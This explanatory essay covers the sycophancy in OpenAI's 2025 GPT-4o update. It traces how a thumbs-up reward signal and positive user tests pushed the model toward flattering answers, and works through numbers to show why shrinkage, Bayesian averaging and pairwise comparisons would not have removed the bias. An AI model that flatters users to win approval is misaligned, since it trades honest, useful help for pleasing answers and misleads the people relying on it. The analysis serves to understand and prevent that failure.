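OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift.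 An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Tests before the release didn't stop it. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their clicks, their choices between side-by-side answers and how much they used the product. The results were positive. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update.

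Shrinkage could not have prevented this, because the error in the clicks was not due to chance. Suppose frank answers serve users better but get 80% thumbs-up, while flattering ones get 84%, each from 100,000 clicks. The sampling error is only about 0.1 percentage points. Adding 100 dummy clicks at 80% lowers the flattering answers' share from 84% to 83.996%. Because both kinds of answer have the same number of clicks, even a stronger prior would leave the flattering answers ahead, and training would still favour them.

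Giving all of ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings less weight in training probably would have helped. But a Bayesian average gives ratings less weight only when they are scarce or noisy, and ChatGPT had plenty of them. They deserved less trust because a user's reaction to an answer is a poor measure of whether the answer was good for them.

The other corrections would not have been enough either. If most users enjoy flattery, the bias would remain even if every user clicked or the ratings were weighted to match the population. A pairwise vote cancels a rater's severity, which affects both answers equally, but it doesn't cancel a taste for flattery, which affects only the answer that contains it. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy separately, but its release process had no test for it at the time. The company said afterwards that it would add one.
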